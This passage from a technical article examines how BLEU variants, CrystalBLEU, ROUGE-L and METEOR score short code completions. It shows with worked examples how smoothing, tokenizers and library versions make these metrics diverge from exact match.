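| 4 | like technique 3, but with smaller replacements for shorter outputs | 0.383 |
| 5 | averages each match count with its neighbours | 0.402 |
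| 6 | blends each precision with a forecast from shorter n-grams | 0.370 |

Technique 3 comes from the official scoring program of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It gives short outputs a higher precision than long ones, because the same replacement count is divided by a smaller total. To counter this, Chen and Cherry's technique 4 replaces 1/2 with ln(length)/5, which is 0.32 for five tokens.

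Technique 5 assumes that the match counts for neighbouring n-gram lengths should be similar. Starting with unigrams, it replaces each count with the average of three numbers: the smoothed count for the length below, the count itself, and the count for the length above. For the completion with the wrong operator, the counts of 4, 2, 1 and 0 become 3.67, 2.22, 1.07 and 0.36. Technique 6 leaves unigram and bigram precision unchanged and assumes that precision keeps falling at the same rate for longer n-grams. Here those precisions are 0.8 and 0.5, so the predicted 3-gram precision is 0.5 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.3125. The technique then adds five imaginary 3-grams with that precision to the real ones, and repeats the process for 4-grams. Technique 7, which the table omits, applies technique 4 and then technique 5's averaging.

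Chen and Cherry tested which version agreed best with people, using human comparisons of translations from an annual translation contest. For each pair where a judge had preferred one translation, they checked whether BLEU scored that one higher. For translations into English, the rank correlation was 0.165 without smoothing, 0.226 with Lin and Och's rule and 0.236 with technique 7, which did best. This means BLEU agreed with the judges on about 58% of pairs without smoothing and about 62% with technique 7, if ties count as half. For translations out of English, the correlations were lower, from 0.119 without smoothing to 0.187.

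These results support using some kind of smoothing but only weakly favor any particular kind. When Chen and Cherry averaged sentence scores to rank whole translation systems into English, the rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.887 for every technique and also without smoothing. They explain that every technique gives fairly low scores to the sentences that need smoothing, so the systems end up in a similar order. That reasoning does not carry over well to code completion, because translated sentences usually contain many 4-grams, while a large share of completions contain none, and some scoring programs give those completions very high scores.

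### What a correct short completion scores

Code that implements these rules must also handle totals of zero. The Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), a popular Python library for processing text, includes a BLEU module, *BLEU Score*, by Lee, Li and colleagues. To avoid dividing by zero, the module raises every zero total to 1 before smoothing. A correct three-token completion then has a 4-gram precision of 0/1 instead of 0/0. Lin and Och's rule turns this into 1/2, whereas it would have turned 0/0 into 1/1.

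With that one change, NLTK's version of the rule (method 2) assigns precisions of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2 to a correct single-token completion, which then scores 0.595. The table shows the scores for completely correct completions under several settings.

| Scoring program | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Och's rule, empty totals left at 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
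| NLTK, no smoothing (method 0) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| NLTK method 1 | 0.178 | 0.316 | 0.562 | 1.000 |
| NLTK method 2 (Lin and Och) | 0.595 | 0.707 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| NLTK method 3 | 0.354 | 0.595 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| NLTK method 4 | 1.000 | 0.221 | 0.576 | 1.000 |

Without smoothing, NLTK replaces a zero precision with the smallest positive normal floating-point number, about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A correct three-token completion, which has no 4-grams, then scores about 10⁻⁷⁷, which rounds to 0 in a table.

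The odd-looking scores in the row for method 4 follow from NLTK's code. The formula divides by the logarithm of the length, which is 0 for a length of 1, so NLTK does not smooth one-token outputs. Their empty precisions stay at 0, and the last step skips any precision that is not above 0. Only the unigram precision remains, and the score is 1. With two tokens the smoothing applies and produces very small replacements, so a correct `return total` gets 0.221. NLTK also halves the replacement count that the paper's equation gives for the first zero, which lowers the score of the wrong-operator line from 0.383 to 0.322.

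NLTK's `auto_reweigh` option, which is off by default, avoids the problem for correct completions. When the output has fewer than four tokens, it uses only the n-gram lengths that the output contains, so a correct completion of any length scores 1.

The effect on a benchmark average can be large. Suppose every line in a test has ten tokens, a test case starts at each of the ten positions, and a model gets all of them right, so exact match is 100%. With method 2, seven completions score 1 and the other three score 0.841, 0.707 and 0.595, so average BLEU-4 is 91.4 on a 100-point scale. With no smoothing it is 70. Even with smoothing, then, a model with no wrong completions can score 8.6 points below the maximum, and the gap grows as the references get shorter.

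Papers often don't fully specify their smoothing. Van der Heijden's thesis describes Lin and Och's method as adding 1 to the total n-gram count, without mentioning the matches. Taken literally, that would score a perfect five-token completion 0.795 instead of 1. The thesis probably added 1 to the matches too, but a reader would need the code to tell whether a correct single token scored 1 or 0.595.

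### A wrong token that scores 0.841

Some programs also add 1 to the unigram counts. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports this variant in the code of a well-known model for describing code in English and calls it BLEU-NCS. If the totals for n-grams longer than the completion are 0 before smoothing, a completion that consists of one wrong token has a unigram precision of (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 1/2 and three other precisions of 1/1, which gives a score of 0.841. A correct token scores 1, which is only 16 points higher on a 100-point scale.

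The score falls as a wrong answer gets longer. If the reference has the same length, two wrong tokens get 0.639, three get 0.452 and five get 0.230. Under this rule, a single wrong token scores far above the five-token line with one wrong operator, which gets 0.537. A model that got every case wrong in a test of single-token completions would have an exact match of 0% and a BLEU-4 of 84.1. Lin and Och did not smooth the unigram counts, and noted that a translation with no matching words would therefore get zero.

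Different variants can give the same score to a right and a wrong completion. A BLEU-4 of 0.841 could come from a correct three-token completion under NLTK's method 2 or a wrong single token under BLEU-NCS. A score of 0.707 could come from a correct `return total` under method 2, or from an incorrect `return count` under Lin and Och's rule with empty totals left at 0.

### Averaging or pooling

Pooled BLEU avoids empty totals in another way. A two-token completion adds nothing to the 3-gram and 4-gram counts, so it needs no smoothing as long as some longer completion in the test has a matching 4-gram. Suppose a test has three cases, and the model writes the shopping-cart line correctly, writes a second copy of it with the wrong operator, and writes `return total` correctly. Exact match is 2/3, or 0.667.

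| Method | BLEU-4 for the same three completions |
|---|---|
| Average of single scores, no smoothing (NLTK) | 0.333 |
| All counts pooled, no smoothing | 0.698 |
| Average of single scores, NLTK method 2 | 0.746 |
| Average of single scores, Lin and Och's rule, empty totals left at 0 | 0.844 |

The pooled precisions are 11/12, 7/9, 4/6 and 2/4. The short completion contributes two of the twelve unigrams and none of the 4-grams, so it has little influence on the result. Pooling is better for measuring the amount of correct code, while averaging per-completion scores is better for measuring the share of good suggestions, because a developer sees each suggestion separately. However, averaging makes the result depend on the smoothing.

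### How variants change published results

Shi and colleagues measured how much these differences matter in code summarisation, where a model writes a short English description of a piece of code. They ran five models on a dataset of Java methods and scored the same summaries with six versions of BLEU from earlier studies. The table gives the scores for three of the models.

| Variant | How it works | CodeNN | Astattgru | Deepcom |
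|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-DM | averaged, no smoothing, old NLTK version | 51.98 | 50.87 | 40.18 |
| BLEU-DC | averaged, NLTK method 4 | 36.50 | 35.77 | 24.46 |
| BLEU-NCS | averaged, add one for all n | 33.78 | 32.64 | 22.26 |
| BLEU-CN | averaged, add one from n = 2 | 33.07 | 31.98 | 21.18 |
| BLEU-RC | averaged, tiny constants in place of smoothing | 26.32 | 25.87 | 13.74 |
| BLEU-FC | pooled, no smoothing | 26.04 | 27.11 | 12.14 |

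Deepcom's score for the same summaries ranges from 12.14 to 40.18, depending on the version of BLEU. The ranking of the models can change too. Astattgru is ahead of CodeNN in the pooled version and behind it in the other five. Deepcom is last in all six versions, but the original papers reported 38.17 for Deepcom and 19.61 for Astattgru, which made the weaker model look nearly twice as good. Shi and colleagues also found studies that compared their own scores with scores copied from earlier papers that had used a different version of BLEU.

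Software errors caused part of the spread. When smoothing was off, the 3.2 versions of NLTK left out any precision that was zero, which would raise the wrong-operator line's score from 0 to more than 0.5. CodeNN's summaries scored 51.98 with this version and 26.32 with later ones. Method 4 had different errors in several versions, and its score for the same summaries went from 36.50 to 42.39 to 28.35 as the library changed. In version 3.5, the precision for an output of fewer than five tokens could exceed 700%. Shi and colleagues reported the fault and wrote the correction that NLTK adopted in version 3.6. The fault was worst in very short outputs, so any study that scored code completions with method 4 in version 3.5 has reason to recalculate.

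They also asked five experienced developers to rate how close 300 generated summaries were in meaning to the originals. For single summaries, the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.32 without smoothing, 0.37 for the variant that adds one to everything, 0.47 for Lin and Och's rule and 0.54 for the corrected method 4. The pooled version did worst on groups of summaries, with a correlation of 0.37 on groups of 100, compared with 0.65 for method 4. These results are evidence against smoothing the unigrams, but they don't show which method suits code, because English summaries are usually longer than the end of a line of code, and method 4 gives the odd scores in the earlier table only to outputs of one to three tokens.

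Fixed labels for BLEU scores are unreliable for the same reason. In Google's guide to translation scores, 10 to 19 means the gist is hard to get and 40 to 50 means a high-quality translation. Deepcom's summaries fall into both bands, depending on the BLEU variant. Jin and colleagues use similar terms for code edits that scored 8.52 and 13.30, and conclude from scores below 19 that the predictions "lack clarity". There is little support for that label, because the guide was written for translated sentences and their scores count subword tokens of Python code.

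### Leaving out the n-grams that all code shares

Smoothing deals with too few matches, but code also produces matches that mean very little. In the two loops from the previous section, the reference is `for i in range(10):` and the completion is `for name in users:`. Three of the completion's five tokens (`for`, `in` and the colon) match. With Lin and Och's rule and the brevity penalty, its BLEU-4 is 0.174, higher than the 0 that the completion with the wrong operator gets without smoothing.

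Eghbali and Pradel (2022) call such runs "trivially shared n-grams". Their metric, *CrystalBLEU*, counts every n-gram of one to four tokens in a large body of code and removes the most frequent ones (500 in the published code's example) from both the matches and the totals. If `for`, `in` and the colon are among those removed, the two loops have no matching tokens left. The rest of the BLEU formula, including the brevity penalty, is unchanged.

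The length of the list is a setting, like the smoothing method. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), which tests models that write driving scenarios, follows the CrystalBLEU developers' advice to remove 500 n-grams and gives their recommended range as 100 to 1,000 for Java and C++. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) removed only 50, but even that cut GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 0.325 with ordinary BLEU to 0.107. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored slightly higher than DeepSeekCoder on BLEU (0.266 to 0.260) but slightly lower on CrystalBLEU (0.080 to 0.084).

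Eghbali and Pradel judged CrystalBLEU by its *distinguishability*, the average score for pairs of programs that do the same thing divided by the average for pairs that do different things. They found that CrystalBLEU separated similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times more effectively than BLEU and CodeBLEU. *CodeBERTScore* (2023), which introduced a metric that compares tokens by a neural network's internal representations, reports a ratio of 5.96 for CrystalBLEU on Java and 6.94 on C++, and above 9 on both languages for its own metric.

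This evidence has two problems. Naik reports an objection from CodeBERTScore's developers that anyone can raise the ratio by changing the scale. If equivalent pairs all score 0.6 and other pairs all score 0.3, the ratio is 2, and squaring every score makes it 4 without changing the order of any two pairs. The choice of pairs matters even more. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025) first reproduced the high ratio, with 8.60 for CrystalBLEU, then replaced the non-equivalent pairs with ones that shared much more of their text. CrystalBLEU's ratio fell by 95.3%, the largest drop of the four metrics tested, to about 0.4, so programs with different behaviour now scored higher on average than equivalent ones.

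The replacement pairs resemble the near misses that a good completion model produces. The wrong-operator line shares almost all its text with the reference, including `total`, `item` and `price`, which are too project-specific to be on a list of common n-grams. Filtering out common n-grams can even remove the error from the unigram count. If `+=`, `-=` and the dot are all on the list, the three remaining tokens are all correct.

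The whole reference for a short completion may be `break` or a closing bracket. If that token is on CrystalBLEU's list of common n-grams to ignore, a correct completion has no n-grams left to count. CrystalBLEU therefore suits comparisons between whole functions better than line completion, where a common token can be what the developer needed next.

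## ROUGE-L and METEOR: order, recall and scattered matches

ROUGE-L and METEOR match single tokens and handle order separately, so one wrong token does not break several n-gram matches at once, as it does in BLEU-4.

### The longest common subsequence

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) presented a package of scores for comparing machine-written summaries with human ones. The L in ROUGE-L stands for the *longest common subsequence* (LCS). A subsequence is what remains of a text after deleting any number of tokens and keeping the rest in order. The LCS is the longest subsequence that two texts share.

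Unlike the longest common subsequence, the longest common *substring* allows no gaps. For the reference `total += item.price` and the wrong-operator candidate `total -= item.price`, the longest common substring is `item . price`, which has three tokens. The longest common subsequence also includes `total`, so it has four.

A program finds the LCS with a table much like the one for Levenshtein distance, but one that counts matches instead of edits. Let C(i, j) be the length of the LCS of the first i tokens of the completion and the first j tokens of the reference.

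- C(i, 0) = C(0, j) = 0, since an empty text shares nothing with any other.
- If token i of the completion equals token j of the reference, C(i, j) = C(i−1, j−1) + 1.
- Otherwise, C(i, j) is the larger of C(i−1, j) and C(i, j−1).

| | empty | `total` | `+=` | `item` | `.` | `price` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **empty** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **`total`** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **`-=`** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
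| **`item`** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **`.`** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **`price`** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The tokens match in row `item` and column `item`, so that cell holds 2, one more than the cell diagonally up and to the left. The bottom right cell holds the LCS length of the full lines, which is 4.

### From the subsequence to a score

Precision is the LCS divided by the length of the completion, and recall is the LCS divided by the length of the reference. Lin combined them in a formula with an adjustable weight, β:

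F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (recall + β² × precision)

With β = 1 this is the ordinary F1, which simplifies to 2 × LCS / (completion length + reference length). The string-matching libraries compute the same ratio on characters instead of tokens. The wrong-operator candidate has a precision and a recall of 4/5, so its F1 is 0.80.

A larger β makes recall count for more. In the summarisation contests where Lin tested the package, organisers set β so high that only recall mattered. A completion that contains the whole reference then scores 1, however much unwanted code follows it. A ROUGE-L figure therefore needs to be labelled as recall, precision or F1.

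ROUGE-L doesn't depend on where the wrong token falls. A five-token line with one token replaced always scores 0.80, while smoothed BLEU-4 ranges from 0.447 to 0.752 depending on the token's position. Lin regarded this as a weakness of ROUGE-L, because four matches in a row score the same as four isolated ones. ROUGE-W, a variant in the same package, gives extra credit for unbroken runs. If a run of k tokens counts as k², the wrong-operator line has runs of 1 and 3, which give 1 + 9 = 10, so it scores √10/5, or 0.632. An error in the last token would give 0.8, and an error in the middle 0.566.

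Izadi and colleagues treat a ROUGE-L of 50 (on a 100-point scale) as moderate accuracy with significant gaps or errors, and 80 as a completion that closely resembles the intended code. The wrong-operator line scores 80 even though it subtracts every price. Any five-token line with one wrong token scores 80, whether the error is harmless or serious.

Changing the order lowers ROUGE-L more. If the reference is `copy(source, target)` and the model swaps the arguments, all six tokens match, but the LCS can include only one of `source`, the comma and `target`, so it has four tokens and F1 is 0.667. Lin gave a similar example with the reference "police killed the gunman". The reordered "the gunman police killed" contains two correct pairs of words, but the LCS can include only one of them, so ROUGE-L is 0.5.

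ROUGE-L works on short completions because it doesn't need n-grams of a fixed length. With a lexer's tokens, a completion identical to the reference scores 1 at any length. When both are one token long, ROUGE-L equals exact match.

Average F1 over many completions can be lower than both average precision and average recall. A user asks how this is possible in *Which tokenizer does "rouge" metric uses under the hood?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum. Suppose one completion is a single correct token from a five-token reference, and another has five tokens, one of which matches a one-token reference. Their precisions are 1 and 0.2, their recalls are 0.2 and 1, and both have an F1 of 0.333. Average precision and recall are both 0.6, but average F1 is 0.333. A large gap between average F1 and the other two averages means that many completions are much too short and many others much too long.

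For texts of several sentences, Lin defined a summary-level version, usually listed in software as `rougeLsum`. It compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the output and counts the reference words that match in any of them. If each line of code counts as a sentence, the order of the lines no longer matters. For example, if the reference is `items = load(path)` followed by `total = len(items)` and a model writes the two lines in reverse, the program would normally crash because it uses `items` before creating it. The summary-level version still gives 1, while ordinary ROUGE-L gives 0.5 because the LCS contains 6 of 12 tokens.

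### What Google's package removes before counting

Most Python users calculate ROUGE with Google's `rouge_score` package or a tool built on it. According to Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation*, the package is meant to replicate the results of the original Perl program. By default, it lowercases the text, replaces everything except letters and digits with spaces, and splits the result at the spaces. The documentation for TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score*, which imitates the package, and for MMEval, another scoring library, describes the same replacement.

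Removing punctuation does little harm to a news summary, where punctuation carries little of the content. In code, it deletes every operator and bracket, so the reference `total += item.price` and the wrong-operator line both become `total item price`.

| Candidate | ROUGE-L F1, lexer tokens | ROUGE-L F1, Google's default |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Unspaced copy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
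| Wrong operator | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| Cut short | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Equivalent rewrite | 0.667 | 0.857 |

Under the default tokenizer, `x == y` and `x != y` get a perfect score against each other, as do `return 1` and `return -1`. The tokenizer also removes underscores, so `user_name` matches `user.name`, and lowercases text, so the class `Item` matches the variable `item`.

The opposite error happens when a completion is only punctuation. A correct `)` or `{` has no letters or digits, so no tokens remain and the package returns 0. RepoEval has some targets like this, so a model with 100% exact match on it would have a ROUGE-L below 100.

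The researcher has to replace the package's tokenizer, because it deletes operators even if the researcher first splits the code with a lexer and joins the tokens with spaces. Hugging Face's ROUGE script, which uses Google's code, has an optional argument for this. TorchMetrics removes punctuation in a separate normalizer, so a researcher using it has to replace that too.

The lexer must also handle unfinished code. Otten's (2022) bachelor's thesis from Delft, *User Evaluation of InCoder Based on Statement Completion*, used a custom tokenizer that behaves like Python's own but doesn't stop with an error when the code is incomplete.

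The separate `rouge` package may also give slightly different results from the official program, according to its page, *Full Python ROUGE Score Implementation (not a wrapper)*. If a paper cites only Lin's article, the reader can't tell which program produced the scores or whether they include operators.

### How METEOR pairs tokens

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, set out to fix several faults of BLEU in machine translation. One is that BLEU can match common words without deciding which word corresponds to which. METEOR therefore begins with an *alignment*, which pairs each token of the output with at most one token of the reference. It builds the alignment in three stages:

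- The exact stage pairs identical words.
- The stem stage takes the words still without a partner and pairs those with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers". It uses the Porter stemmer, a set of rules that strips endings from English words.
- The synonym stage pairs the remaining words if they share a meaning in WordNet, a dictionary database that groups English words by sense.

Each stage makes as many pairs as possible. If several alignments have the same number of pairs, METEOR chooses the one with the fewest crossings. Two pairs cross when their tokens appear in opposite orders in the output and the reference.

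Code repeats tokens such as `self`, dots and brackets, so this choice often arises. Suppose the reference is `self.total = self.price` and the model stops after `self.total`. The fewest-crossings rule pairs the completion's three tokens with the first three in the reference. NLTK's version (Krishna, *Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score*) works differently, although its comments describe the same rule. It starts from the end of the completion and pairs each token with the last unmatched copy in the reference. The completion's `self` and dot therefore pair with the second copies in the reference, while `total` pairs with the only `total`. As a result, the completion's score is 0.387 in NLTK and 0.446 under the published method.

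### Fmean, chunks and the penalty

From the number of pairs, METEOR calculates precision (P) and recall (R) and combines them with most of the weight on recall:

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

It then measures how scattered the pairs are. A *chunk* is a run of paired tokens that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. Fewer chunks mean the order agrees better with the reference.

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³

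Score = Fmean × (1 − penalty)

For the wrong-operator line, P and R are both 0.8, so Fmean is 6.4/8 = 0.80. The four matches form two chunks, `total` and `item . price`, so the penalty is 0.5 × (2/4)³ = 0.0625. The score is 0.80 × 0.9375 = 0.75.

| Candidate | Matches | Chunks | Fmean | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 5 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Unspaced copy | 5 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
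| Wrong operator | 4 | 2 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Equivalent rewrite | 4 | 2 | 0.769 | 0.721 |
| Cut short | 3 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.613 |

METEOR ranks the equivalent rewrite above the truncated line, while ES, smoothed BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L with lexer tokens rank them in the opposite order. This happens because METEOR deducts much less for the rewrite's extra tokens than for the truncated line's missing ones, not because it detects the equivalence.

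The cube keeps the penalty small unless the matches are very scattered. Replacing one token in a five-token line gives a score of 0.794 if the error is at either end and 0.75 if it is anywhere else. Swapping the arguments in `copy(source, target)` leaves six matches in five chunks, for a penalty of 0.289 and a score of 0.711, compared with 0.667 from ROUGE-L and 0.359 from smoothed BLEU-4.

METEOR's penalty for scattered matches can't exceed one half, even when the words are completely out of order. In NLTK's *Sample usage for meteor*, the reference is "The cat sat on the mat" and the output is "on the mat sat the cat". All six words match and the score is 0.5.

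### Correct completions that score below 1

The exact copy in the table gets 0.996 because METEOR's penalty applies even to a perfect match, which has one chunk. For an exact copy of n tokens, P and R are 1, so Fmean is 10/(1 + 9) = 1. The n matches form one chunk, so the penalty is 0.5 × (1/n)³ and the score is 1 − 0.5/n³.

| Tokens in a correct completion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
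| METEOR, 2005 formula | 0.500 | 0.9375 | 0.981 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.9995 |

The loss is negligible for a translated sentence, but a correct one-token completion loses half its score. It ranks below the five-token line that subtracts the prices, and level with the shuffled sentence about the cat.

METEOR's developers removed this effect from their program in December 2006. The Perl code by Banerjee, Lavie and Agarwal (2004) now checks for identical texts and sets the penalty to 0 if every token in both texts has a partner and there is only one chunk. The check also accepts stem matches, so a text that differs from the reference only in a plural ending can score 1.

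The developers had also retuned the formula for English, with a penalty of 0.28 × (chunks / matches)^0.83. Without the check, a correct five-token line would score only 0.926, so the check matters more than it would have in 2005.

NLTK has no such check. Krishna's code keeps the settings from 2005, and in NLTK's test the expected score for an identical six-word sentence is about 0.9977, which is 1 − 0.5/6³. Hugging Face's METEOR has the same default settings. A correct one-token completion can therefore score 0.5 with NLTK and 1 with the official program, if the official program's punctuation setting doesn't remove the token.

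The loss on a benchmark depends on how many completions are very short. In the earlier test of ten-token lines, with one correct completion from each starting position, NLTK's METEOR averages 94.0 out of 100, while ROUGE-L with lexer tokens averages 100. Banerjee and Lavie instead calculated a whole system's score from pooled counts. Here the pooled counts are 55 matches in ten chunks, which give a score of 99.7.

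Results in Otten's thesis fit this pattern. Otten tested InCoder with programmers who used it in their own editors, and compared its suggestions with the lines they ended up with. For the 638 one-token suggestions, exact match was 29.62% but METEOR was only 17.72. If every correct suggestion had scored 1, METEOR could not have been lower than exact match. The 2005 formula would give each correct suggestion 0.5, which would add 14.8 points to the average, and partly correct suggestions could account for the rest. Otten doesn't name the METEOR program, and one that deletes punctuation could also have lowered the average by giving correct brackets 0.

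Agarwal, Banerjee and Lavie (2007) explain in *The METEOR MT Evaluation System, Version 0.6* that the official program removes everything except letters and digits unless the user asks it to keep punctuation. They found that keeping punctuation did not significantly increase agreement with human judgements of translations. For code, the default makes `total += item.price` and `total -= item.price` identical, so the check for identical texts gives the wrong operator a score of 1.

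### Stems and synonyms in identifiers

Matching related words helps in translation because words like "start" and "begin" often mean the same thing. On the Arabic-to-English test data, Banerjee and Lavie found that METEOR with exact matching alone had a correlation of 0.312 with human ratings of single sentences. Adding stems raised the correlation to 0.329, and adding synonyms raised it to 0.347. For Chinese, the corresponding figures were 0.293, 0.318 and 0.331.

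In code, a name refers to one particular definition. If a timer object has a `start` method but no `begin` method, `timer.begin()` fails. NLTK's METEOR matches the two words as WordNet synonyms and scores the failed call 0.996, the same as an exact copy. Writing `item.cost` in place of `item.price` also scores the same as an exact copy, because WordNet lists "cost" and "price" as synonyms.

Python keywords can match this way too. WordNet groups "return" with "yield", as in the return or yield on an investment. In Python, `return total` ends a function and hands back a value, while `yield total` makes the function produce values one at a time. NLTK scores either line 0.9375 against the other, the same score as an exact copy.

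Matching words by their stems causes similar errors. `price` and `prices` match, although programmers often use the plural for a list and the singular for one element. `sorted` and `sort` also match, but Python has a built-in `sorted(items)` and no built-in `sort(items)`. All these completions have an exact match score of 0.

The credit makes more sense for a name that the completion introduces. Calling a new variable `begin` instead of `start` is not an error, as long as the code after the gap doesn't refer to `start`. But METEOR can't distinguish this case from the failed method call, because it compares only the words.

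METEOR's synonym matching also misses most of the equivalences that matter in code. Liguori, Improta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the assembly instructions `jz` and `je` perform the same conditional jump. WordNet doesn't link them, so METEOR treats them as different. METEOR also gives no credit for compound names such as `startIndex` and `beginIndex` if the tokenizer keeps them whole.

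NLTK's synonym matching is inconsistent even for ordinary words, because NLTK looks up their stems in WordNet instead of the words themselves. `start` matches `begin`, but `large` doesn't match `big` because the stem of `large` is `larg`, which isn't in WordNet.

Versions of METEOR differ in how they match related words. Version 0.6 uses only exact and stem matches unless the user adds synonyms. Version 1.4 includes synonyms for English but counts a synonym as 0.8 of a match and a shared stem as 0.6. NLTK uses exact, stem and synonym matches and counts each in full. Turning off stems and synonyms in NLTK requires passing in a stemmer that leaves words unchanged and an empty substitute for WordNet. Exact matching alone would suit code better, but scores labelled only "METEOR" in a paper probably come from the default settings.

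### Extra tokens and missing tokens

The effect of the nine-to-one weighting is easier to see in a shorter form of the formula. If m is the number of matches, c the length of the completion and r the length of the reference, then

Fmean = 10m / (c + 9r)

An extra token in the completion adds only 1 to the denominator, while a missing token lowers m by 1 and so takes 10 from the numerator. If the model writes the shopping-cart line correctly and adds `print(total)`, Fmean is 50/(9 + 45) = 0.926, compared with a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.714. NLTK lowers the score a little further because it pairs tokens from the end, matching the reference's `total` with the one inside `print(total)`.

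The truncated line `total += item` has an Fmean of 0.625. A completion with the correct line followed by 30 unwanted tokens has the same Fmean, since 50/(35 + 45) is also 0.625. ROUGE-L gives the truncated line 0.75 and the overlong completion 0.25.

Because of the weighting, METEOR also depends on which text is the reference. If the reference is `round(x)` and the model writes `round(x, 2)`, METEOR is 0.893, but if the two are swapped, it is 0.647. ROUGE-L F1 is 0.8 both ways. The two calls return different numbers for most inputs, so an extra argument is no less serious a mistake here than a missing one.

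Banerjee and Lavie preferred recall because it reflects how much of the reference's content a translation covers. Their data supported this preference: across the systems that translated from Chinese, the correlation with human ratings was 0.941 for recall and 0.752 for precision. The case for a nine-to-one ratio was much weaker, since F1 reached 0.948 and Fmean only 0.952. The comparison covered only seven systems, and the developers described the formula as hand-made. Their retuned settings for English weight recall over precision by four to one. With those settings, 13 or 14 unwanted tokens are enough to lower the correct line's Fmean to that of the truncated one.

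Translation systems also rarely kept writing past the end of a sentence, which is a common fault in code models. The fault is rarer when the software cuts the output at the end of the line. Izadi and colleagues cut it there in their editor extension, then labelled the causes of failed completions by hand. They found 205 cases where a model stopped too early and 113 where it stopped too late. The early stops often left out function calls or variables, and the late ones often added them. A recall-heavy score would penalize the early stops much more heavily, but deleting a surplus call is easier than writing a missing one only if the developer notices the surplus call.

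## What the formulas alone show about disagreement with exact match

The earlier sections scored the same five attempts at the line `total += item.price` with one formula at a time. Comparing those results, without running code or asking developers, shows how far the four scores can differ from exact match.

In all the calculations below, a lexer supplies the tokens, and exact match compares the raw text. BLEU-4 uses Lin and Och's add-one smoothing for runs of two or more tokens, with empty totals left at 0. ROUGE-L is the F1 value, and METEOR is the 2005 formula with exact word matches only. Jin and colleagues use the same versions of edit similarity, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, except that they count subword tokens.

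| Candidate | Correct? | EM | ES | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | yes | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Unspaced copy, `total+=item.price` | yes | 0 | 0.895 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Wrong operator, `total -= item.price` | no | 0 | 0.947 | 0.532 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Equivalent rewrite, `total = total + item.price` | yes | 0 | 0.654 | 0.357 | 0.667 | 0.721 |
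| Cut short, `total += item` | no | 0 | 0.684 | 0.513 | 0.750 | 0.613 |

All four partial-credit scores rank the line with the wrong operator, which subtracts every price, above the equivalent rewrite, while exact match gives both 0. Any pass mark low enough to accept the rewrite therefore also accepts the wrong operator, and under edit similarity, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L it accepts the truncated line too.

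The wrong operator scores higher than the equivalent rewrite whatever names the example uses. For any line of the form `x += y`, however long `x` and `y` are, neither `x -= y` nor `x = x + y` can match the token `+=`. The wrong operator matches every other token in the reference, so the rewrite can't match more. The rewrite is also longer, because it repeats `x`, and unmatched extra tokens lower the score in all three token formulas. ES gives the same order, since the wrong operator is always a single edit away from the reference.

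### Four kinds of disagreement

| Disagreement | Example | EM | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss with a high score | `total -= item.price` | 0 | 0.532 to 0.947 |
| Equivalent completion with a low score | `total = total + item.price` | 0 | 0.357 to 0.721 |
| Correct short completion scored below 1 | `break`, where the reference is `break` | 1 | METEOR 0.5, the others 1 |
| Difference in formatting | `total+=item.price` | 0 | ES 0.895, token scores 0.996 or 1 |

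*Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* gives an extreme example of a near miss. The reference is a palindrome checker that compares characters from both ends of a text. Reversing one comparison operator leaves a "surface similarity" of 0.99, which averages the similarity of the text and of the syntax tree, but the two functions agree on none of the test inputs. *An Evaluation of Context Length Extrapolation in Long Code* (2026) makes the same objection to edit similarity, that code with a critical logical error can still score high.

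Longer completions get more credit for a near miss. The table gives the scores for a completion with one wrong token in the middle and no repeated tokens.

| Tokens in the completion | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| 20 | 0.865 | 0.950 | 0.949 |
| 50 | 0.949 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

If a completion has one wrong token, exact match is 0 at any length but ROUGE-L rises with length, so the gap widens as completions get longer. Suppose a model gets each token right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and always writes the right number of tokens. Its average ROUGE-L is at least 0.95 at any length, but its exact match rate is 77% for five tokens, 36% for twenty and 8% for fifty. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes the exact match rate fall less steeply. Still, long completions should have a high ROUGE-L and a low exact match rate even if the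 model is no worse at each token.

A single wrong token often breaks a program. *DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) pairs developers' code with versions that change one method name, argument name, variable or import, and keeps only the pairs in which the changed version fails when run. The original completions average about 16 tokens. If the changed name is one token, a 16-token completion has a ROUGE-L of 0.94.

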